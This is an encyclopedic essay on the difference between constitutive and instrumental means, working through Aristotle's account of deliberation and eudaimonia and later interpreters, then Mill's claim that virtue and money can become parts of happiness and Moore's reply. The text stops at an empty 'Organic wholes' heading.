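# Constitutive means: activities valued as parts of the ends they serve

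## Two ways of serving an end

In the philosophy of action, a constitutive means serves an end by being all or part of it, while an ordinary means serves an end by helping to bring it about. A person can act for both kinds of reason at once. Suppose Ana hid a debt from her friend Ben, and he found out. Now he asks what she thinks of his plan to leave his job, and she tells him the truth, though he will not like it. She does this partly because she thinks Ben will come to trust her again if she is honest with him for long enough. She also thinks their friendship would be worse if she kept him happy with lies, even if he never caught her and trusted her completely.

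Ben's trust is separate from Ana's honesty, which helps to cause it but might fail to. But being honest with Ben is part of being his friend, so the friendship is not a separate result of her honesty. In English, the same phrase covers both relations, since Ana is honest "for the sake of" his trust and "for the sake of" the friendship. Greek also has a phrase that covers both. The phrase in Aristotle that translators usually render as "means" denotes "things toward the end", which, as Saint-Andre (2022) points out in *Means and Ends*, includes constituents as well as instruments.

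An onlooker could not tell from the conversation which reason moves Ana. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticize preference rankings on similar grounds in *Full-Stack Alignment*, a paper on how to represent what people value. Someone may value honesty because it enables trust, or family as part of a flourishing life, but a ranking records only that the person puts honesty or family high. The difference between Ana's reasons matters when circumstances change. If Ben were emigrating tomorrow and she expected never to hear from him again, she would have no trust to win back, and only her idea of what friendship is would still give her a reason to tell him the truth.

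### The terms

An *end* is anything a person pursues, whether or not they ought to pursue it, as Schmidtz (2008) defines the term in *Choosing Ends*. A *final end* is one pursued for its own sake. In Schmidtz's example, somebody who wakes up wanting to run two miles, just to be out there running, has the run as a final end. The conditions for a final end are weaker than Aristotle's conditions for the highest good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Ethics*, the highest good is desirable for itself, is not desirable for the sake of any other good, and is that for whose sake all other goods are desirable. Only one thing could meet all three conditions, whereas a person can have any number of final ends.

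An *instrumental means* is distinct from its end and helps to cause it. Schmidtz's runner, for example, may run in order to be healthy. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, an essay on Aristotle, gives the examples of a cloak against the cold and a drug against pain, where the end is already definite and the only question is what will produce it. A *constitutive means* makes up all or part of its end. In Wiggins's words, its existence "counts in itself as the partial or total realization of the end". If the runner wants aerobic exercise, running the two miles is that exercise. Schmidtz calls the run a "constitutive end", because the runner does pursue it.

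An action can serve an end without causing or constituting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) includes meeting a precondition, as when someone registers for a conference in order to attend it, and preventing an obstacle, as when vaccination prevents an illness that might spoil the school year. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, notes that he must stop writing, get out of his chair and put on his shoes before he can travel to Oxford, but that none of these is part of going to Oxford. Here such steps count as instrumental means because they lie outside the end, and a traveller who could get to Oxford without them would miss no part of the journey.

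Constitutive means are a separate topic from "constitutivism", which Katsafanas (2018) defines in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons* as the view that agents become committed to certain norms simply by acting.

### Components and specifications

Wiggins's "partial or total" covers two different things. A *component* is a constitutive means that is one part of a larger whole. A *specification* is a constitutive means that is a definite way of realizing a vague end, as a run is a way of getting exercise. Schmidtz separates them in a footnote about clothes, where putting on a suit can be a specific way of being well dressed (a specification), while putting on a tie can be a constituent of putting on the suit (a component).

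A component serves its end only in combination with other things, as a tie needs other clothes to make an outfit, whereas a run is exercise by itself. The two also call for different thinking. Schmidtz calls the end of getting exercise "schematic", meaning that nobody can act on it before choosing something definite to do. A runner who notices that a stationary bicycle would also count has to choose on other grounds, such as which is easier on the knees, which takes less time, and whether the noise will bother the neighbours. If these do not settle the choice, Schmidtz advises picking one. Choosing a component, by contrast, means considering how it fits with the rest and what the whole would lack without it.

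A single action can involve both relations. Honesty seems to be one component of Ana's friendship with Ben, along with affection and time spent together, since she can be just as honest with a stranger without being the stranger's friend. Telling Ben what she thinks of his plan is a specification of that honesty, because it is what being honest with him consists of that afternoon.

### Telling a cause from a part

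Three marks usually serve to tell a cause from a part.

One difference is *independent description*, or whether the means and the end can each be described without the other. A pharmacist can describe a drug without mentioning the relief it brings, and a patient can describe the relief without knowing about the drug. But nobody can fully describe a performance of a given sonata without mentioning its measures. The philosopher of science Ylikoski, in an article comparing causal and constitutive explanation, includes this in the definition of constitution, which relates things that "cannot be conceived as independent existences".

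Another difference is *order*. The patient swallows the drug before the pain fades, but a part is present at the same time as the whole, rather than coming first and producing it. Ylikoski therefore calls constitution synchronous.

The remaining difference between the two kinds of means is whether a substitute would do. A patient loses nothing by switching to a cheaper drug that relieves the pain equally well. But if a pianist replaces one measure of a sonata with a different one, the audience no longer hears quite the same sonata.

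The example of a light switch shows that these marks are only guides. Someone turns on the light in a dark room by flicking the switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to illustrate causing, since the flick causes the illumination of the room. Raz uses it to illustrate constituting, since the flick is, in the circumstances, a constituent of turning on the light. The two uses are compatible because, as the encyclopedia notes, "end" can refer to an action or to a state of affairs. The flick causes a state, the room's being bright, and is a constituent of an action, turning on the light.

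By every mark, the flick is a cause of turning on the light, although it is actually a part of that action. Anyone can describe the flick completely, as a finger moving a lever, without mentioning light, and a guest may flick a switch with no idea what it controls. If the lamp is slow to start, the flick is over before the room brightens, and the action isn't complete until then. A second switch by the other door would have worked equally well. Raz guards against this problem of substitutes by adding that the flick is a constituent of this particular act, not of turning on the light as a type of action.

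The marks can also appear when something is only a cause. No one can explain what sunburn is without mentioning the sun, which causes it. A weight lying on a cushion causes the hollow beneath it the whole time it is there, with no delay between cause and effect. When a disease has only one cure, the patient has no substitute for it, but the cure is still only a cause of health.

Some of this can be repaired. Many ends take time, and a part of such an end can easily come before its completion. The opening measure of a sonata, for example, is over before the last one begins. *Diachronic Constitution*, a paper on systems that change over time, treats constitution as a relation that extends through time. It is therefore better to ask whether something comes before the end *begins*. Raz puts on his shoes before the journey to Oxford starts, while the first mile comes before his arrival but is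 still part of the journey.

Whether an activity is a cause of an end or a specification of it affects what could replace it. A substitute for a cause only has to produce the same effect, so if a pill gave all the health benefits of a two-mile run, it could replace the run for someone who runs only for health. It could not replace the run for someone who wants exercise, because swallowing a pill is not exercise, but cycling could, because cycling is a form of exercise. The fact that an activity has a substitute therefore does not show that it was a cause. A specification nearly always has alternatives too, provided that each is itself a case of the end.

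These repairs do not provide a definition, and philosophers of science, who have worked hardest on the problem, have not agreed on one either. Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) proposed, roughly, that a part of a mechanism is a constituent of what the mechanism does if changing the part changes the whole activity and changing the activity changes the part. Baumgartner and Casini report in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that this theory met with decisive criticism and that Craver and colleagues replaced it in 2021. They then examine the replacement. The debate concerns mechanisms such as brains, where experimenters can intervene and measure, and it applies to friendship only by analogy. But if constituents are hard to identify there, asking a person a single question about her own life is unlikely to identify them reliably.

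### "For its own sake" and "for the sake of something else"

Ana can be honest both for the sake of the friendship and for honesty's own sake, because having a further end does not take away every other reason. Schmidtz says that his categories are not mutually exclusive. For example, a person can run two miles for the sake of running and also for health. If a doctor told such a runner that the running did nothing for her health, she would lose one reason and keep the other.

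The two phrases fit together even more closely when the activity is a part of the further end. Ackrill (1980) argues in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* that this is true of *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for something like the best possible life. Its main ingredients are for the sake of eudaimonia and are also ends in themselves, because eudaimonia consists of activities that are ends in themselves. A person who does one of these activities for the sake of the whole is not doing it for a separate, later result.

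A constitutive means need not be a final end. Hardly anyone wants a tie for its own sake; people want it as part of the outfit. Similarly, for someone who runs for exercise and would as happily cycle, the run is a constitutive means but not a final end. A thing is a constitutive means because of how it serves a further end, and it is also a final end only if the person pursues it for itself as well. Schmidtz writes that final ends "as such" are neither constituents of further ends nor instrumental to them. This is compatible with a run being both a final end and a constitutive means, because "as such" limits the claim to what makes something a final end.

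Pruss (2019) finds another way to combine the two, based on an ambiguity in the phrase "pursues y as a means to z". It can mean that a person wants y only as a means to z, or that the person's *pursuit* of y is a means to z. In his example, a psychologist advises Bob to raise his adrenaline for his health, and playing tennis hard to win may be the most efficient safe way to do it. The adrenaline comes from trying to win rather than from winning, and trying may work best if Bob wants the victory for itself. He then pursues victory for its own sake while his pursuit of it serves his health. Ana may be in a similar position, since Ben may trust her soonest if gaining his trust is not her reason for telling him the truth.

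Valuing something as *merely instrumental* does exclude valuing it for its own sake. It means valuing the thing only for what it causes, so that an easier way to cause the same result could replace it without loss. The distinction now matters in practice because interviews that collect people's values, some of them meant to guide AI systems, discard whatever a person holds merely as a means. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried such an interview on 500 Americans, with a language model asking the questions. Edelman and colleagues recommend leaving out criteria such as "acquiring wealth" if values are what makes up living well. Such an interview needs some way to tell the parts of an end from its causes, even for people like Ana, whose honesty is both. The same problem lies behind the "constitutive judgements" from which Edelman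 (2021) derives values in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*.

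## Aristotle: what is toward the end

In Book III, chapter 3 (III.3) of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that "we deliberate not about ends but about means" (W. D. Ross's translation). A doctor, he says, does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade, nor a statesman about whether to produce law and order. Each assumes the end and considers how to reach it.

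Aristotle's claim that nobody deliberates about the ultimate end seems wrong about many of the decisions people find hardest. Suppose Clara is wondering whether to leave a well-paid job so that she can see more of her friends. She is asking what her life should consist of, not comparing two routes to a happy life separate from both. Aristotle himself counts friends among the goods that make up *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness", along with health, honour, wealth and virtue. *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation About Ends* (Cammack 2013) sets out the difficulty that many scholars have seen here. If these goods are means to happiness, people can presumably deliberate about them. But if the goods are also parts of happiness, then deliberating about them is deliberating about the ultimate end, which Aristotle says nobody does.

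### Why "means" is too narrow

The usual solution starts from the Greek phrase *ta pros to telos*, literally "the things toward the end", which Ross and older translators render as "means". The English word suggests a tool, or a step that is over before the result arrives, but the Greek is wider. According to Cammack, Richard Sorabji thought that a thing could be toward an end by being an instance of it, a manner of doing it, or a part of it, as well as by producing it. If Clara wants to be generous to a friend tonight, paying for dinner is an instance of generosity and paying without any fuss is a manner of it, though neither produces generosity as a later effect.

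On the wider translation, Aristotle allows Clara's question. Friendship is toward happiness because it is part of happiness, so she can deliberate about it.

The phrase "what is toward the end" can cover parts of an end as well as instruments, but it need not, and the rest of the chapter offers support for both readings. Aristotle describes people who ask which of several means would produce the end most easily and best, and who trace a chain of causes back to something they can do themselves. This is how one looks for an instrument. But he also compares deliberation to the analysis of a geometrical figure, in which a student starts with the figure she wants and works back to the line she must draw first. That line is one of the figure's sides, so it is part of the figure rather than a separate cause of it.

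### Parts and necessary conditions

Aristotle draws a sharper distinction in the *Eudemian Ethics*, his other main ethical work. In I.2 he asks his readers to settle what living well consists in, and to distinguish this from the things without which nobody can live well. The conditions of being healthy, he says, are not the same as being healthy. Some conditions, such as breathing, waking and moving, are common to nearly everything, since without them nothing good or bad would happen to us. Others are specific to one goal, as eating meat and walking after dinner are to keeping in good physical shape. He adds that people disagree about what happiness is because some of them mistake its necessary conditions for parts of it.

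Aristotle distinguishes the parts of a good life from the things a good life requires. Breathing, for example, is necessary for health but is not a part of it. Similarly, a man who was never happy in the years when he had no steady income may be right that he cannot live well without one, but this does not make an income part of what a happy life is. Anyone who looks for the parts of a good life by asking "Could you live well without it?" will therefore include necessities such as income along with parts such as friendship.

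In this chapter, Aristotle says that there are two lists and explains how people come to confuse them, but he gives no procedure for deciding which list friendship belongs on.

### Chosen for itself and for happiness

In *Nicomachean Ethics* I.7, Aristotle grades ends by how final they are. People choose wealth, flutes and tools in general only for the sake of something else. They choose honour, pleasure, understanding and every virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. They would choose each of these even if nothing resulted from it. They never choose happiness for the sake of anything else.

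The words "even if nothing resulted from it" test whether a thing would still be worth choosing without its consequences. Ana's honesty passes if she would tell Ben the truth on the eve of his emigration, with no trust left to win. Passing shows that something is a final end, but not that it is also part of a larger one, and the clause in which Aristotle connects the two is ambiguous. He says that people choose honour and the rest for happiness because they suppose that "through them" they will be happy. The Greek preposition, like the English "through", can introduce a cause, as when a patient recovers through a drug, or a part, as when a traveller crosses France through Burgundy.

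Other passages limit how an action can be toward an end. Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* opens by distinguishing ends that are activities from ends that are products beyond the activities. The end of shipbuilding, for example, is a ship, and in such cases the product is better than the activity. In VI.5 Aristotle applies this to the difference between making and doing. Making has an end other than itself, while doing does not, because good action is itself the end. If a brave stand in battle is a case of doing, then it cannot serve happiness the way shipbuilding serves a ship, and the obvious alternative is that it is a part of happiness.

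Yet brave actions seem to have ends beyond themselves. Hirji (2018), in *Acting virtuously as an end in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, points out that Aristotle sometimes describes virtuous actions this way, and that it would be strange if he did not, since nobody would choose to go into battle for no further purpose. A soldier holds a bridge so that his city will survive. If a treaty could save the city, he would not look for a fight in order to be brave.

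Holding the bridge is an instrumental means to the city's safety, and holding it for that reason may also be part of the soldier's living well. Part of what makes him brave is that he stands there for the city's sake, since a man who held the bridge to show off would be doing something else. If the enemy crossed by another bridge, the soldier could fail to keep the city safe and still live well.

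### The doctor's reasoning

Aristotle uses the word "part" in an account of practical reasoning in *Metaphysics* VII.7, where he explains how a craft produces its results. A doctor reasons that health is a certain condition, such as a balanced state of the body, so if this patient is to be healthy, his body must be in balance, and if it is to be in balance, it must be warm. The doctor continues until he reaches something he can do at once, in this case rubbing the patient. Aristotle remarks that warmth in the body is either a part of health or leads, directly or by several steps, to a part of health.

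So one chain of thought can contain both causal and constitutive relations. Rubbing causes warmth, while balance, on this account, is what health consists in. Martha Nussbaum cites the passage to show that Aristotle regards the whole chain as deliberation. If he does, then some deliberation is about what an end consists in. Cammack replies that the Greek verb for deliberating, *bouleuesthai*, does not occur here or in any of the other passages Nussbaum cites. Aristotle's word for what the doctor does is "thinking". That is a fair point about vocabulary, but the doctor still reasons directly from what health is to what he should do.

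Aristotle makes a second medical comparison in *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.12, where he imagines someone asking what use theoretical wisdom is if it produces nothing. He answers that wisdom does produce happiness, but in the way health is productive, not in the way medicine produces health, because wisdom is part of virtue as a whole. The Greek is so compressed that editors have to supply what health produces.

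### Greenwood's two kinds of means

L. H. G. Greenwood, who edited Book VI in 1909, used this sentence to draw the distinction in general terms. He wrote that a means to an end may be either a component part of it or wholly external to it. The suet, flour and currants are component means to a boiled pudding, while the fire, basin and cloth are external means. If looking at beautiful pictures is part of happiness, the trip to the gallery is an external means to happiness, and may be worth making even if it is dull or unhealthy. In VI.12 Greenwood therefore supplied the word "happiness". Medicine is an external means to health, but health and wisdom are components of happiness.

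He thought Aristotle did not see the distinction clearly. In his view, Aristotle perhaps sensed it only in the sentence in VI.12, and elsewhere confused the two notions because they shared a name.

Greenwood also wrote out the reasoning for each kind of means. For an external means, he reasons that whatever leads to the end ought to be done, and this action leads to it, so this action ought to be done. For a component means, the end is the sum of all actions of a certain kind, and this action is of that kind, so it ought to be done. In his example, adapted from Aristotle, someone's end is to avoid unwholesome food. This dish is unwholesome, so she should avoid it.

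Greenwood uses the same name for refusing a dish and for the suet in a pudding, but the two are not quite alike. Refusing one bad dish is a case of avoiding bad food, and someone who refuses nine bad dishes out of ten has achieved most of what she wanted. Suet is an ingredient of a pudding, not a case of one, and flour and currants without it are not nine-tenths of a pudding. In the terms used here, suet is a component and the refusal is closer to a specification.

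He took the final end to be contemplation, based on the last book of the *Ethics*. He therefore counted acts such as grasping a geometrical proof, rather than courage and justice, as the components of happiness, and good moral actions as external means to those acts. Two readers could accept his distinction and his pudding example and still disagree about what Aristotle included in happiness.

### Happiness as a whole with parts

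Ackrill took up that disagreement in his lecture on *eudaimonia*, first published in 1974, in which he answered critics who thought Aristotle had muddled his account of happiness. W. F. R. Hardie, for instance, had suggested in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* that Aristotle was "fumbling for the idea of an inclusive end", by which Hardie meant a plan for satisfying one's various desires in an orderly and harmonious way. Hardie thought Aristotle mostly settled instead for one dominant end, contemplation. Jaakko Hintikka thought Aristotle was so used to explaining things by their purposes that he had to treat even actions he valued in themselves as means to something further.

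Ackrill replies that there is no muddle if a part can be for the sake of its whole. In his example, buying a club is a preliminary to playing golf, whereas putting is itself playing golf, though not all of it. In a somewhat different sense, playing golf while on holiday is having a good holiday, not preparing for one.

Golf is part of a holiday in a "somewhat different sense" from the one in which putting is part of golf. The rules of golf require putting, so nobody can play a proper round without it. A holiday doesn't require golf, and the same person might have gone sailing and had just as good a time. Golf is part of her holiday, and it is also her way of making a vague end definite. If happiness is like the round of golf, its parts are the same for everyone, but if it is like the holiday, they may differ from person to person.

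Ackrill looked to the end of I.1 for evidence that Aristotle had such a relation in mind. After saying that bridle-making is for the sake of riding, and riding for the sake of strategy, Aristotle adds that it makes no difference whether the ends are the activities themselves or something further. But an activity that has no product cannot serve another activity by supplying it with one, as the bridle-maker supplies the rider with a bridle, though it can serve the other activity by being part of it.

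Ackrill reads the grades of finality in I.7 in the same way. The most final end is never sought for anything else, he says, "because it includes all final ends". He also relies on Aristotle's remark there that happiness is the most desirable thing without being counted as one good among others. If it were counted that way, Aristotle says, adding even the smallest good would make it more desirable. Nothing could be added to a whole that already contained everything worth having for itself. Fuentes, in *The Necessity of Practical Wisdom*, describes this as an argument from the meaning of the words. If some good worth choosing for itself lay outside happiness, then happiness together with that good would be a better life than happiness alone, so happiness would not be the best life.

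In *Nicomachean Ethics* I.7, Aristotle says that people choose honour both for itself and for the sake of happiness. Reading honour as a part of happiness explains this better than any rival reading. A golfer may likewise putt both because she enjoys it and as part of her game.

However, the argument from addition is weaker than it looks, because the Greek is ambiguous. Ackrill's reading requires the participle to mean "if it *were* counted", but it can also mean "when it *is* counted". On the second reading, Aristotle is saying that happiness is better than any other single good and better still when another good is added to it, so happiness does not contain all goods.

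The inclusive reading also leaves open how the parts of happiness fit together. Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle around AD 200, compared happiness to a city, which is more than a number of citizens because it also has a constitution. Happiness can likewise include many goods and still have a structure. But Aristotle does not explain in I.7 what that structure is, or how much honour to trade for how much understanding.

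Book X poses the greatest difficulty. Aristotle says in X.7 that complete happiness is the activity of the best thing in us, and that this activity is contemplation. In X.8 he ranks the life of practical virtue second. If happiness is a whole with parts, it is hard to see why he would call one part by the name of the whole. Fuentes also objects that Aristotle says he is writing to make people good, not to define terms. This objection is weaker, since Aristotle also says near the start of the work that people who know what the good is are like archers with a target to aim at.

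### Happiness as one activity

In *Aristotle on the Human Good* (1989), Richard Kraut begins from Book X and argues that happiness consists of one kind of good, the excellent activity of reason. Contemplation is the best form of this activity, and a life of practical virtue is happy in a second-best way. Friends, honour, health and pleasure are good, but they are not parts of happiness. They are for its sake because they help people engage in excellent activity and keep it up.

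Kraut can read X.7 and X.8 literally. His view also fits the warning in the *Eudemian Ethics*, since wealth and good birth look far more like necessary conditions of a good life than like parts of it. Those who accept Ackrill's inclusive reading have to explain why happiness should not also include wealth.

The difficulty arises when virtue serves the end. Suppose an astronomer leaves her calculations to help a neighbour whose kitchen is on fire. If helping is good for its own sake and lies outside the contemplative happiness she has made her end, it is unclear in what sense she helps *for the sake of* that happiness, which she has just interrupted. On Kraut's account, as Fuentes presents it, such goods keep their own worth because they belong to the second-best life. Fuentes objects that this contradicts the opening of the *Ethics*, where every good serves one further end, and that it would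 mean adding goods to happiness could improve it. The first objection is harder to answer than the second, which has force only for readers who already share Ackrill's view of the participle.

On a harsher version, which Fuentes attributes to John Cooper, practical wisdom supplies money, housing, leisure and whatever else a thinker needs. Fuentes argues that this would turn practical wisdom into a craft, which Aristotle says it is not. Fuentes instead proposes that practical wisdom is a stage of development people must reach before they can acquire theoretical wisdom, as a student must grasp some rules of algebra before she can solve problems with equations. He relies on a line in VI.13 where Aristotle says that practical wisdom does not rule over theoretical wisdom but provides for its coming into being, as medicine does for health. This would explain why a contemplative needs a good character,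 but it does not make her character part of her happiness, since something that comes before an end and makes it possible is still outside that end. Fuentes adds that people never lose practical wisdom once they have it, so in a sense the happy person has both kinds of wisdom. But it does not follow that practical wisdom is part of that person's happiness.

In *Happy Lives and the Highest Good* (2004), Gabriel Richardson Lear argues that a lesser good can serve a higher one by *approximating* it, whereas Ackrill and Kraut both assume that one thing can serve another only by causing it or being part of it. Her model is Aristotle's claim in *On the Soul* II.4 that animals, which cannot live for ever, produce offspring like themselves in order to share in the eternal as far as they can. The offspring are neither a cause nor a part of an eternal life for the parent, but by producing them the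 parent gets as near to eternity as a mortal thing can. Similarly, Richardson Lear argues, someone who judges correctly what justice requires of her has grasped a truth, though one about a changeable, practical matter. Her action comes as close to contemplation as practical life allows, and in that sense it is for the sake of contemplation.

This would explain how a just act can be worth choosing both for itself and for something higher, since the excellence it has in itself is what it shares with contemplation. Aristotle gives this some support in X.8, where he says that human life is happy so far as it contains a likeness of the gods' activity, which is contemplation. But his list in I.7 includes honour, and receiving honour is not much like contemplation. That chapter also describes what people suppose when they choose, and few soldiers on a bridge are thinking of theoretical wisdom. Richardson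 Lear can reply that her claim is about what makes the soldier's action good, not about his thoughts. Her claim would then answer a different question from Clara's, since approximation would not enter into Clara's deliberation about her job.

If Richardson Lear is right, Aristotle also uses "for the sake of" for things that are neither instrumental nor constitutive means. On this reading, something can be for the sake of contemplation because it resembles contemplation, without being part of it.

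### Whether reason reaches ends at all

Terence Irwin argued in 1975 that much depends on whether people can reason about what happiness consists of. If reason can only find means to an end that desire has already chosen, he wrote in a passage that Cammack quotes, then it "cannot influence our choice of ultimate end". People associate that view with David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions, and it would be an odd view for Aristotle, who gives the intellect a large place in living well. Irwin avoids it by appealing to what he calls constituent "means". When people use practical intelligence to work out what happiness consists of, they are reasoning about the end itself, and this can give them new wishes. Clara may begin with only a vague wish to live well. If she concludes by reasoning that friendship is part of living well, she will want something she did not want before. Wiggins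 drew a similar lesson from the same texts at about the same time.

In VI.12 Aristotle says that virtue makes the goal correct and practical wisdom makes the things toward it correct, which is awkward for Irwin. Gao (2021), in *Aristotle on the Role of Practical Intellect in Determining the Ends*, discusses Jessica Moss's defence of the plain reading, on which virtue and practical wisdom have these separate roles. On her account, people acquire virtue of character by habituation, which trains the non-reasoning part of the soul, and this training alone supplies their ends.

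Gao replies by pointing to Aristotle's intended audience. Aristotle wants listeners who already have good habits, and he compares their souls to earth prepared for seed. The stated purpose of his lectures is to make these listeners good, which would be unnecessary if good habits were enough for virtue. Gao argues that someone with a good upbringing can tell that a particular act is generous but does not yet know what generosity is or why the act counts as generous. Aristotle also distinguishes acting merely in accordance with correct reason from acting in a way that involves it. A young man who always takes his aunt's excellent advice acts merely in accordance with reason, because his aunt does the reasoning.

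This is a good argument that reason has some part in fixing ends, but it does not show that the reasoning is deliberation. Gao suggests that people come to understand generosity by something like induction, generalizing from many particular acts, and then adjust their general view and their judgments of cases to fit each other.

Cammack builds her interpretation on that difference. She holds that Aristotle meant what he said in III.3 and that it does not make ends irrational, because deliberation is only one kind of reasoning. On Aristotle's account, people deliberate about practical matters in their own power, not about the solstices, the weather, the chance of finding treasure or the political system of Scythia. When he discusses happiness, he speaks of considering, searching for, examining and defining it, and Cammack knows of no Greek text that refers to deliberating about it. He assigns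 the grasp of ends to *nous*, or intellect. Irwin's worry therefore depends on treating "not a matter of deliberation" as if it meant "not a matter of reason".

Cammack also argues that the wide translation of *ta pros to telos* is self-defeating. If the things toward an end include deciding what counts as the end, then "deliberating about the end" no longer means anything, and Aristotle would have had no reason to deny, as he does several times, that people do it. Some scholars reply that he means only that the end is fixed during a single deliberation, and that a doctor who does not ask whether to heal did once ask whether to become a doctor. Cammack answers that this confuses the end of medicine with a person's purpose in taking it up. A student chooses medicine with a view to her own happiness, but she does not decide that doctors heal, because healing is part of what medicine is.

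Translations obscure some of the evidence. In Ross's version of I.7, people "choose" honour and virtue both for themselves and for happiness. But the verb there is *haireisthai*, which Cammack would translate as "desire" or "pursue". Aristotle uses a different word, *proairesis*, for choosing one thing before another, and he says in the *Eudemian Ethics* that nobody chooses in this sense to be healthy; people choose to walk or sit down for the sake of their health. In Cammack's view, nature makes happiness and its constituents the ends of human beings. Even a man who piles up money without limit cannot make wealth his ultimate end; he has misunderstood the end he shares with everybody else.

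Part of this argument goes too far. Cammack discusses Wiggins's example of someone who wants an amusing evening and has to work out what would count as one. She replies that a trip to the pub, a game of pool and a night of television are three possible means to an amusing evening, and that nobody needs to define the phrase before choosing among them, since individuals don't decide what words mean. Cammack is right that the person is not defining a phrase, but specifying what her own amusing evening will be is different from defining the phrase. Someone who chooses pool knows that other people's amusing evenings are different, but the game is still what her evening consists of, whereas the taxi to the pool hall only gets her there. Calling both the game and the taxi "means" brings back the ambiguity that made Ross's translation a problem.

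Cammack's case about Aristotle does not depend on that reply. It allows virtue to be a part of happiness, and she describes the bad man as misunderstanding the role of virtue "within" happiness rather than simply as a means to it. But she denies that people can decide what the parts of happiness are. Nussbaum had written that we can always ask of friendship whether life would be less rich and complete without it. Cammack answers that for Aristotle this is not up to us, because life simply would be poorer. She allows that people may rank the goods that make up happiness, and may put one before another in a particular situation. So Clara can deliberate about whether to give up her salary for more evenings with her friends, but she can only find out, not decide, whether friendship belongs in a good life.

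## Mill, Moore and Lewis: parts of happiness and parts of valuable wholes, 1861–1946

On Cammack's reading of Aristotle, human nature already determines what belongs to a happy life. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), held that something could become part of a person's happiness during her life. He needed this idea to defend his claim that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end.

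### Mill's problem

Mill thinks that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only proof that something is visible is that people see it. Each person desires her own happiness, so happiness is a good. To show that it is the *only* thing desirable as an end, he must also show that people never desire anything else as an end. Yet he admits that some people seem to want virtue, money or fame for their own sake.

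Mill accepts that people desire virtue for itself. He says they ought to, because the general happiness is best served by people who love virtue even when it does no good on a particular occasion. He argues that virtue and other things desired for themselves do not compete with happiness, because they are parts of it. Music and health, he says, "besides being means", are "a part of the end". Aristotle had similarly said that people choose honour both for itself and for the sake of happiness.

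Virtue and money, unlike music and health, have to become parts of happiness. At first, Mill says, people have no more reason to want money than a heap of glittering pebbles, except for what it will buy. But because money helps them get many things they enjoy, they come to associate it with enjoyment, and some end up wanting it for itself. Their desire to have money can keep growing even as they lose interest in everything it could buy. Having money now makes such a person happy, and failing to get it makes him unhappy, so Mill concludes that he desires it as part of his happiness. Virtue goes through the same change, which psychologists have since looked for in experiments on means that come to feel like ends.

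Mill still has to explain why a virtue someone loves for itself is part of her happiness rather than a separate end. If Ana loves honesty for its own sake, Mill answers, she desires it because being honest gives her pleasure or because the thought of being dishonest pains her. He also claims that desiring a thing for itself and finding it pleasant are the same psychological fact under two names, and he asks readers to check this by observing themselves and others.

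Mill expects the objection that people of firm character often do the right thing without thinking of any pleasure, and carry on when the pleasure has gone. He accepts this and puts it down to habit. People begin by willing something because they desire it, and later they may desire it only because they will it. He calls this settled state of the will "a means to good, not intrinsically a good". Oddly, this implies that if Ana has told the truth for so many years that it no longer pleases her and lying would not pain her, her honesty has stopped being part of her happiness, even though her friends can rely on it more than ever.

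Some readers think Mill meant that Ana's end is the pleasure of being honest, not honesty itself. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill’s Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) describes this reading, on which Mill denies that anyone desires virtue for its own sake and explains why some people seem to. This reading keeps happiness as the only final end, but it requires not taking Mill's talk of "parts" literally. It would also make Ana's honesty merely instrumental, since a pill that gave her the same pleasure would serve her end just as well.

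### The miser

Mill's account of association applies to anything that regularly accompanies pleasure, however foolish it is to love. This helps the account describe what people desire, since some people, such as misers, do love money for itself. The difficulty arises when Mill goes from saying that the miser wants money for itself to saying that money is part of his happiness. According to Mill, such a person "is made, or thinks he would be made, happy" by having it, but these are different conditions. A man who is sure that a full strongbox would make him happy, but who fills it and feels as anxious as before, was wrong about what his happiness would include.

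Mill does limit the desires people should acquire, but only according to how they affect others. The love of money, power or fame often makes a person harmful to those around him, while the love of virtue makes him a blessing to them. Mill therefore thinks utilitarians should tolerate the love of money until it does more harm than good to the general happiness, and should encourage the love of virtue as strongly as possible. A miser who cheats nobody and enjoys counting his coins is within this limit. On Cammack's reading, Aristotle could tell this miser that he is mistaken about happiness, whereas Mill could say only that he would have been happier loving something else, if that were true.

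So the account may correctly describe what this miser's happiness consists of, but he cannot use it to decide whether money belongs in a good life. The account could also become trivial. If "part of happiness" meant only "desired for itself", then everyone, whatever they wanted, would by definition desire only happiness for itself. Mill avoids this by tying happiness to pleasure.

### Moore's coins

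G. E. Moore attacks that tie with pleasure in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. Moore asks whether the miser's actual coins are supposed to be in his mind and part of his pleasant feelings. If coins and feelings are not distinct, he says, nothing is, and a cab-horse might as well be St Paul's Cathedral. In Moore's view, Mill had called money desirable only as a means, then admitted that people desire it for itself, and hid the contradiction by treating a means to an end as a part of that end. Moore also accuses him of confusing what people desire with what is desirable.

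If happiness is a feeling, Moore is right that a miser's coins cause his happiness but are not part of it. The miser can describe the coins without mentioning how he feels about them, and undetected forgeries would have pleased him just as much. Moore is less fair when he says that Mill treats a means and a part as the same thing. Mill claims that something that was only a means can become a part, as when a child who took up the piano to please her parents comes to love playing it.

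Mill could also reply that happiness is a life made up of activities a person enjoys, rather than a feeling they cause. Playing the piano could then be literally part of the girl's happiness. Some of Mill's wording supports this, since he gives music as an example of a pleasure, much as someone might say gardening is one of her pleasures and mean the gardening itself. But in the same passage he calls the things people have learned to love "sources" of happiness and pleasure, which makes them sound like causes.

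The reply also works better for music and virtue than for money. Coins are not activities, so at most owning or counting them could be part of the life the miser enjoys. Mill comes close to saying this when he writes that "mere possession" makes the person happy.

### Organic wholes

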